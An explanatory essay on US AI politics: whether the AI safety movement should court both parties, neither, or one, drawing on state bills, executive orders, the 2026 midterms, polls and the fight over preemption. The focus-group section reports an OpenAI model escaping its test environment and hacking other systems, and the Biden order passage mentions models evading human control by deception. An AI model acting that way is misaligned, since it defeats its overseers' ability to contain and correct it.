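# Should AI safety stay bipartisan or ally with one US political party?

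## How AI safety became a party question in the United States

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. A loose movement of researchers, donors, advocacy groups and activists presses for that effort in politics. In the United States, much of what they want requires federal law, including mandatory testing of powerful models, duties to report dangerous ones and, in some proposals, a halt to building powerful models. Such laws need votes in Congress and usually the president's signature, and the movement disagrees about which politicians to seek support from.

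For years, there was little disagreement about whether AI safety should ally with a party, because Democrats and Republicans were not clearly divided over AI. Now President Trump, a Republican, wants companies to build AI fast and under few rules, while Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November 2026, plan a long list of AI bills. But several prominent Republicans want AI restrained, and Democrats disagree among themselves about how far to go. Political scientists call the process by which people's views on an issue come to follow their party polarization. On AI, it is well under way but far from finished.

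### "Bipartisan", "nonpartisan", and a case that fits neither

People in this debate use "bipartisan" and "nonpartisan" almost interchangeably, but the words mean different things. A measure is bipartisan when elected members of both parties publicly support it. A group is nonpartisan when it takes no side in elections or party disputes, regardless of who agrees with it. In a one-party alliance, the movement relies on a single party for votes and champions, and helps that party win in return.

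Public First Action is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and gets most of its money from the AI company Anthropic, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. It funds three super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Defending Our Values, led by Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, supports Republicans. Jobs and Democracy, led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, supports Democrats. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes the third, Public First PAC, as bipartisan, while Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes it as nonpartisan.

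The network is two partisan campaigns with a common sponsor. Each party arm, looked at alone, behaves like a one-party alliance, but the network as a whole supports candidates of both parties. It is not nonpartisan, because it took a side in Nebraska by running ads for Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator seeking reelection there. "Bipartisan" is closer, but Stewart and Carson have both left Congress, and the network will produce a bipartisan measure only if politicians whom the two arms helped elect later sign the same bill.

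Groups on the other side of the AI fight work in much the same way. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Think Big, the Democratic arm of an industry-backed network, praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and that an ad in Texas promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

### Early agreement in the states, and its limits

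Congress made no progress on AI regulation between 2019 and 2022, but state legislatures considered more than 150 bills, many of which drew votes from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined why in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed 129 state legislative offices in the winter of 2021–22 and traced four AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. In the survey, 65% of legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

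Jacobson and colleagues' explanation is that AI was still a vague issue. Nobody had settled what kind of problem it was, neither party owned it, AI developers had not yet learned to lobby, and party leaders had given legislators no cues. Sponsors could therefore attach AI to whichever existing field of policy had the most favorable politics, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping." They name four things that can set off a party split: how people define the problem, what legal tool they propose, who joins the debate, and which field of policy the issue is attached to.

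In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican state representative in Idaho, sponsored a bill on the software that courts use in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The first version required proof that these tools were free of bias, but opponents denied that they were biased. So Chaney and his allies dropped the requirement and argued instead for transparency, a right to see how the tools worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. Support from the bail industry, whose business the software threatened, also helped.

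In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 rule that employers must tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment called for some of those employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small bloc of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provision. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a much tougher law restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics testified or wrote in support of it, and its backers raised other concerns besides racial discrimination.

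Legislators split wherever arguments about racial equity dominated the debate. The strength of the policy tool also mattered. In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans accepted them to head off stronger ones.

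This evidence is limited because only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted replied, all four cases are bills that passed, and none of those bills concerned catastrophic risk. It is reasonable to apply the lesson to Congress and to the most powerful models, but doing so is an inference.

A larger survey is further evidence that the parties' early agreement on AI was limited. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, polled about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and a new sample of about 500 a year later. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans agreed that government should regulate AI. This 32-point gap existed before the release of ChatGPT, and well before any president had made AI a party matter. By 2023 the figures were 84% and 68%, which halved the gap to 16 points. Democrats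 and Republicans expected fairly similar effects from AI but differed over what government should do about them, a kind of disagreement between the parties that is much older than AI.

The gap narrowed in a year when Democrats and Republicans in Congress were working together on AI. Hatz and colleagues count 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation before a Senate subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed a licensing scheme for advanced models together. That autumn the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, held a series of closed forums for senators, but none of these efforts led to a comprehensive law.

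### The Biden order and "woke AI"

With Congress stuck, on October 30, 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its firmest provision required the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. The order's examples were models that help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control by deception.

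Developers had to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Until the department set its own threshold, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The rule did not require companies to get permission to train or release anything.

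All of those provisions concerned catastrophe, but the order ran to dozens of pages and covered much else. In one of its eight guiding principles, Biden committed AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights", and the order warned about bias in hiring, housing and healthcare. Even its definition of red-teaming listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" alongside unforeseen system behavior. Because the order combined these subjects, a reader who disliked its treatment of one had little reason to exempt the other from criticism.

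Many conservatives strongly disliked part of Biden's executive order on AI. Their complaint about "woke AI" is that developers train models to give left-leaning answers, or to refuse conservative ones, and present the slant as responsibility. In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave them an example when it responded to requests for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers by drawing some of them as Black and Asian. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, saying that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The same kind of objection had triggered the Colorado insurance fight, and it was now national.

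Political slant and catastrophic risk are different concerns. Slant is about what a model says and whose values shape its answers, while catastrophic risk depends on what the model can do, or help someone do, whatever its politics. A model that answers every political question with perfect neutrality might still guide a stranger through making a pathogen, and one that lectures its users about privilege might be unable to harm anybody.

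Conservatives do have a serious reason to worry about safety rules. Developers use much the same training methods to stop a model from explaining nerve agents and to stop it from telling an offensive joke. An agency with the power to decide which outputs are "safe" could use that power to restrict speech. Preventing dangerous uses is different from preventing offensive speech, but that difference won't do much to reassure someone who expects such abuse. This is a reason to limit safety rules to named dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, much as Chaney limited his Idaho bill to transparency.

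### From Paris to the December order

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (notes to the US Code, Counsel Stack). Three days later, he signed another order telling his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

Three weeks after that, on February 11, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. The summit series had begun in Britain in 2023 with a focus on AI safety but had been drifting away from the subject, as Shivaram (2025) reported. Vance pushed it further. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry. In the same speech he took up the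 complaint about woke AI, promising that American AI would be "free from ideological bias", according to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

Reactions were predictably divided. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. Deseret News (2025) reported that European officials and some technology leaders were startled. Vance declined to sign the summit's closing statement. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift between the United States, Europe and China, and reported critics' warnings that the outcome could be disastrous.

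In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacobson and colleagues count the new name and the Paris speech among the signs that AI policy was becoming a partisan issue. The center continued to test advanced models for national security risks, but the word "safety" had become politically awkward.

The next fight was over state AI laws, which states had kept passing while Congress passed no broad AI law. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on enforcing the state laws, and in December Trump signed an executive order against them. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national framework. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so full preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter, still needs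 Congress. Party lines on AI were hardening but not yet consistent. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed one bill to write Trump's framework into law. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a pro-safeguards group with an arm for each party, bought its first ad to support that bill and Blackburn's child-safety bill.

### The warnings of autumn 2026 and the election

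*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September 2026 even leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were calling for a slower race, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called pacing the frontier. Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. His former AI adviser David Sacks told the labs to slow themselves down if they were so worried, and not to use Washington to slow their competitors. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, agreed with Sacks, rejected an emergency pause and proposed a summit.

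Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but on little else. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee.

Not all Republicans followed Trump either. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that AI development must slow. Hawley was investigating "existential risk". John Thune of South Dakota was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrow bill that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Basu still thought consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, whichever party won Congress.

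Democrats won the 2026 midterms by a wide margin. From January 2027, they will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). Trump remains president until January 2029. Before the vote, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

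Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, set out the arithmetic, using an estimate of 259 House seats:

| To do this | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 senators | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 senators | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 representatives | 31 |

Getting from four Republican senators to eleven may be easier than it looks. Sarah Binder, who studies the filibuster at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four might well attract a dozen. Democrats can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and block Trump's nominees without any Republican help.

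The outgoing Republican Congress mostly promoted AI and passed no law restricting it. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats plan many bills on AI systems and data centers. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before the election, but doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If AI did decide few votes, Democrats will have the power to legislate on it but little mandate from voters for any particular policy.

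The AI safety movement has four broad options. It can work with both parties and look for bills that members of each will sign on to. It can work with neither, and instead publish research, advise whoever asks, and stay out of elections. It can court Republicans, because the president who holds the veto is a Republican and overriding him would need Republican votes. Or it can side openly with Democrats, who will run the committees from January, and help them win the presidency in 2028.

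## The case for working with both parties or with neither

Working with both parties and working with neither are different strategies, but people defend them with much the same argument:

1. A federal AI law will need votes from both parties.
2. Voters have not yet split by party over AI safeguards, so politicians of both parties can afford to support them.
3. If the parties do split, AI legislation will stall, as climate legislation did.
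4. The movement can stay out of the party fight if it tries.

### Counting the votes

A bill needs at least four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and eleven to override a veto. Democrats have now won between 260 and 262 House seats, so an override there would take 28 to 30 Republicans, slightly fewer than under the first counts.

To end a filibuster, then, Democrats must win over one in eleven Republican senators. To override a Trump veto, they need one in four Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans, so an override is harder in the Senate. These figures hold only if every Democrat votes yes. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto their bills.

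Congress overrode one of the ten vetoes of Trump's first term. In January 2021, both houses passed the annual defense bill over his veto. One of his complaints was that the bill left in place the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. AI rules might survive a veto more easily inside a bill like that, which most Republicans want anyway, than on their own.

In autumn 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal tried to pass a bill requiring the Energy Department to test advanced models and assess risks such as loss of control. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites.

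John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar were working on a separate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the Senate talks the most likely route to a law that year, but reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft from the negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that the two sides had not agreed on the text and that his committee would not take it up before the election.

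Part of the trouble was disagreement over policy. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed a light-touch approach and would not let a weak federal standard override state laws, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump was also an obstacle, having called the danger a "hoax". Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch that week, at the height of the alarm, had not covered AI regulation in any depth.

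Thune was more encouraging. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quoted him as saying that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me". Nine days later, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reported his view that Trump was "not really dug in" against them. Whether he is right matters a great deal, because a bill's sponsors need four Republican senators if Trump would sign it and eleven if he would not. Hawley, Thune and Cruz would be three of them. Thom Tillis, a Republican who disputed the word "hoax", is retiring.

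Solender notes that Congress still passes large bipartisan laws after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. These laws are evidence that sponsors can win enough Republicans to end a filibuster. But President Biden supported and signed all three, so they don't show whether such a bill could become law if the president opposed it.

So it is correct that no federal AI law will pass before 2029 without Republicans. That doesn't mean the movement itself must court both parties, because Democratic senators could bargain with Hawley whoever the movement's donors had backed. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer in November for the leadership of the Senate Democrats, is a partisan figure, yet he promised to move bipartisan AI bills and to set up a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer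 Senate Majority Leader*).

### What voters of each party want

Four polls from 2026 broke down their answers by party. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, which a Democratic and a Republican firm conducted together in May. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online opt-in panels, in June. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* draws on the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations.

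| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Balara (Fox News) | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | The most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
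| AI Policy Institute | Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |
| Axios (Harris) | My opinion of AI improved in the past year | 35% | 44% |

Majorities of both parties want safeguards. The gap between them is largest on Annenberg's question, and the wording probably explains a good part of it. Trump runs the government, so Republicans who say it has done too little are criticizing a Republican administration, whereas Fox's question didn't involve blaming anyone. Just over half of Republicans still said the government had done too little.

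The AI Policy Institute's figures warrant some caution. The institute asked voters whether they preferred guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control or a policy that held only users responsible for illegal acts, so it's not surprising that the guardrails won. It also calls the differences between the parties "negligible", but its sample is too small to support that. The sample included about 339 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of roughly seven points for that group if the full sample's is 4.2. A measured gap of five points could therefore mean no gap, or one of more than ten.

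Voters already split by party on international cooperation. In the Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. This is awkward for those in the movement who think only a treaty can stop an AI race.

The parties are moving apart in how much they like AI, which is a separate matter from whether they want rules for it. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X are widening too. Anthropic, which had fought the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, has a gap of one point. People can like AI and still want safeguards, so this doesn't have to erode Republican support for them. But it does make it easier for Republican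 politicians to present a safety bill as an attack on something their voters like.

The parties split much more when a poll question names politicians. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats said yes, as did 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap is large, though it was the smallest for any issue the researchers tested (immigration, inflation and the economy had gaps of 75 or 76 points). Annenberg, Fox and the AI Policy Institute all finished interviewing by mid-June, three months before Trump called the danger a hoax, so Republican opinion may have shifted since.

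### Which arguments work on both sides

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August, in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial up or down as they listened to messages about AI risk. The script that worked with all the groups began with current problems, including lost jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then moved to recent incidents, then to catastrophe, and ended with specific remedies such as government testing and a "kill switch".

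In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives grudgingly came to accept regulation, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

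Focus groups are good for finding out which words people stumble over, but they cannot show how many voters a message would win. Engagious gives neither the size of its groups nor the name of its client. The rounds are also hard to compare because the August script changed in other ways. It replaced a line about AI making people dumber with one about dehumanization, and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. The Hugging Face story may well have made the difference, but the test could not isolate its effect.

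Participants in the first round supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A politician could therefore argue for a testing law by pointing to its more immediate benefits. Child safety looks like the easiest issue for the parties to agree on, because even people who saw no harm to themselves from AI worried about children's education and development. Concern about jobs is less evenly shared between the parties. Annenberg found that 50% of employed Democrats feared losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

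### The climate analogy

People who want AI safety to stay out of party politics often point to climate change. Climate campaigners had a message meant for everyone, about saving the planet for our children. But their remedies threatened particular industries, which spent decades and a lot of money making climate look like a left-wing cause. Those remedies also resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international agreements. Then activists took up other left-wing causes, and skeptical Republicans concluded that supporting climate action meant supporting those causes as well. People who draw this comparison argue that AI safety has the same weaknesses and will also come to be seen as a left-wing cause unless its supporters are more careful.

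Research on party cues, the signals that voters take from politicians, supports some of this. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous welfare plan or a strict one and told them which party backed it. Liberals supported the strict plan if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one if they thought Republicans did. Most of the students denied that party had influenced them. The political scientist Frances Lee found that the Senate divides more along party lines on issues the president has taken up, even issues that have little to do with ideology.

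Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage of climate change. They found that messages from prominent Democrats were more common than denials from prominent Republicans, and that Republican voters grew more skeptical in response. If they are right, both the fossil fuel industry's campaign and the advocacy of famous Democrats made Republicans more skeptical.

Politicians of both parties are now sending such cues about AI. Examples include Trump's "hoax" posts and a letter that Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen on November 19. He named AI safety as one of three priorities on which Democrats should "audition" for the 2028 presidential election, and wanted a select committee on AI that would help make Democrats the party Americans trust. He also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.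 The movement has good reason to welcome the policy in the letter, but presenting it as a way to help Democrats is exactly the kind of partisan framing that the climate analogy gives reason to avoid. Restraint by activists would not have stopped him from writing the letter.

Polarization stalled bipartisan climate policy, though not climate policy altogether. John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, campaigned on capping emissions. A year later only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap them, and the Senate never voted on it. Democrats passed a very large package of clean-energy subsidies in 2022, and Republicans cut much of it back in 2025. Neither bill got a single vote from the other party. When one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress, it can act quickly on a polarized issue, but the next government can undo the result.

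Even that route is mostly unavailable for AI safety legislation. Democrats passed the 2022 law through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but covers only taxes and spending, so a duty to test models would be hard to include. The lack of a party split doesn't guarantee progress either. Congress passed no broad AI law in 2023, when the parties were getting along fairly well.

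The two cases also differ in ways that favor AI safety. Oil companies did not ask Congress to slow them down, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly in September 2026 that they wanted a slower race. This advantage may be smaller than it looks, because industry money still pays for a large campaign against strict rules, and executives' warnings did not sway the conservatives Engagious studied.

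### Can anyone stay neutral?

The simplest way to try to stay nonpartisan is for the movement to argue only for what it needs, such as testing, licensing and treaties, while its prominent members keep quiet about immigration, housing and the Middle East. Every opinion on an unrelated subject puts off some people who would otherwise have agreed. It also invites the suspicion that someone who says humanity is in danger but spends so much time on zoning doesn't fully believe it.

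The rule has few downsides, and much of it is sensible, but it is hard to decide what counts as unrelated. Some people in the movement think disaster is most likely to come from a small group using AI to seize power, so they see concentrated power as part of the main subject. The same question arises for jobs and children. The message that did best in the dial tests opened with several causes that a strictly single-issue movement would avoid.

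A quieter option is to keep salience, the attention that voters and politicians pay to an issue, as low as possible. Staff and experts settle technical provisions in committee, party leaders never have to take a position, and no one has anything to campaign on. This may still work for minor provisions, like the budget of a testing office, but it looks much less realistic for a major law. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) cite an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hickok and Rotenberg, who work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also object on principle. They supported Schumer's aim of a bipartisan law, but they think he made a serious mistake in 2023 when he took the Senate's AI work behind closed doors.

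In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects that stock market listings will soon make employees of AI companies rich, and that many of them will want to spend money on AI safety. Only a handful of groups could take that money now. He would like to see many separate groups, each speaking to one camp in its own terms, such as national security hawks, pro-technology moderates or left-wing populists. No group would have to be neutral, because the field as a whole would provide the balance. Leicht argues that opponents would find a concern shared across many camps harder to attack than a small cluster of similar organizations. He also argues that a bill needing 60 votes must have supporters who can explain it to very different constituencies.

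Leicht takes seriously the objection that the movement would achieve more by concentrating its money and following a single strategy. On this view, Democrats will lead on technology regulation and cannot win elections if labor unions and child-safety groups oppose them, so the movement should work with those groups and stop hedging. Leicht replies that each additional dollar achieves less. A fairly small amount can get a politician to care about AI safety, but winning a contested election is far harder, as the movement learned in a costly New York primary. He says less about the risk that groups with different messages may still share donors. A reporter who traced the donations could present the variety he considers healthy as one industry's employees buying both parties.

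### A coalition that can block but not build

Left and right can agree on a general demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both on the right, signed it. So did Susan Rice, a senior official under Presidents Obama and Biden, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders appeared at the same Washington event on AI. This range of support does not make the statement bipartisan in the sense that matters for legislation, because signing it committed no member of Congress to any bill.

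A much harder test came in June 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, they wanted to turn the most ambitious state rules for frontier models into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, AI companies would get preemption of many state laws on AI development.

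Prominent AI safety groups refused to accept it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with ties to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads ignored the safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat also undercut the draft.

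Leicht traces the refusal to the alliance that had fought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. It ranged from unions and child-safety groups to right-wing populists, and it was very good at blocking proposals. But most of its members had not joined because of catastrophic risk, and would never give up state laws to reduce it. Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and that it would probably have failed anyway. He is more bothered by the lesson for the next politician who cares about safety and is willing to bargain, which is that the safety movement may run ads against politicians who propose something new.

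The opponents had good reasons too. They expected a better offer later, since states kept passing laws and voters were paying more attention every month. If the federal standard turned out weak, preemption would leave people with less protection than before, which was also Cantwell's objection. They could also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI, the least popular proposal it tested. But another 50% would let states regulate only until Congress passes a law of its own, and they might accept Trahan's trade, depending on what that law contains.

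By September Trahan and Obernolte were promoting the Frontier Act, a bill that limited preemption to three years. Trahan said at the Washington event that the bill should "just be the start", and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Some safety advocates still disliked the preemption clause.

The opponents' decision to wait looks better after the election than it did in June, because Democrats can now write the first draft. They will still need those four or eleven Republican senators, and the negotiators' September draft suggests that preemption will again be part of the deal. As the bargaining goes on, companies will build more powerful models without a federal law. If the groups that rejected the June draft want a bipartisan law, they will have to decide which federal rules would be strong enough to justify giving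 up state ones, and persuade allies who care mainly about children or jobs to accept the trade.

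## The case for courting Republicans

Any federal AI law before 2029 needs either Trump's signature or at least eleven Republican senators willing to override him. Some people in the AI safety movement conclude that its main job is to persuade Republicans. They argue that Republicans will hold the executive branch until January 2029, by which time some of the most important decisions about AI may already have been made. They add that part of the right already distrusts AI companies and wants to restrain them, and that advocates can make the case for AI safety in conservative terms.

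### Who will be in charge when it matters

How much the first premise matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Someone who expects it in the late 2030s can wait for a friendlier president, but anyone expecting it in 2027 or 2028 has to deal with the current one.

The president can do a lot without Congress. His officials influence which chips companies may sell to China, which models federal agencies buy, and how seriously the government tests new models. They would also manage the first days of an AI emergency and conduct any talks with Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists several AI policies that Trump made by order, including a July 2025 ban on federal use of models with "ideological biases".

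The midterms weakened this premise somewhat. In 2025 Republicans also ran both houses of Congress, so a sympathetic Republican chairman could schedule a hearing or a vote. Democrats will control scheduling from January. Bills will still need votes from Republican senators, but the most valuable person to persuade is now Trump, who is much harder to win over than Josh Hawley.

### What the populist right objects to

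The populist right consists of conservatives who distrust large technology companies and want AI restrained. Its best-known figures have different complaints, only some of which concern losing control of AI.

| Politician or activist | Main objections | Overlap with fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, senator from Missouri | Lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, the power of technology companies | Large: his testing bill with Blumenthal covers loss of control |
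| Steve Bannon, former Trump adviser and host of the *War Room* show | Superintelligence itself, and unelected technologists deciding the country's future | Large: he signed the call for a ban |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene, former representative from Georgia | Federal interference with states' rights | Some: she warned that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years |
| Ron DeSantis, governor of Florida | Preemption, harm to children, censorship of conservatives, data centers' use of power and water | Some: he rejects the idea that machines should supplant people |
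| Marsha Blackburn, senator from Tennessee | Harm to children, AI copies of musicians' voices, bias against conservatives | Little |

An ally doesn't need to share every motive. A senator who votes for mandatory testing because chatbots have harmed teenagers casts the same vote as one who fears human extinction. But motives affect how long an ally stays. An AI company could satisfy someone who objects to left-leaning answers by training a model to give right-leaning ones, which would make it no safer. Child-safety rules might satisfy Blackburn without affecting the most powerful models.

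Another weakness is that the Republicans willing to defy Trump on AI may be the ones with the least influence over him. Greene, for example, fell out with him in late 2025, mainly over other matters, and resigned from Congress in January 2026.

Elon Musk had far more influence. He has warned about AI for years, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and supported a California safety bill in 2024. He then spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans win. Many people in the movement hoped he would raise their concerns in the White House. Instead, he spent his months there cutting the federal workforce, quarreled publicly with Trump, and kept building his own models. The leaders of his company's AI unit, SpaceXAI, were among those who called for a slower race in September 2026, as Basu reported. A few weeks later, when Trump decided AI should be called "super intelligence",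 Musk said he would rename the unit SpaceXSI (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*).

### The moratorium fight

The best evidence that Republicans will restrain the AI industry is their revolt against the 2025 moratorium on state and local AI laws. House Republicans put the moratorium into Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House version would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

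In mid-May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed the bill with the moratorium still in it on May 22, by 215 votes to 214. In June, Republican Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and said she would have voted no, which would have defeated it.

Ted Cruz made the ban a condition on federal broadband money so it could go in a budget reconciliation bill. States that enforced their AI laws could lose grants. On June 27, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate and House leaders to remove the provision, though they supported the rest of the bill.

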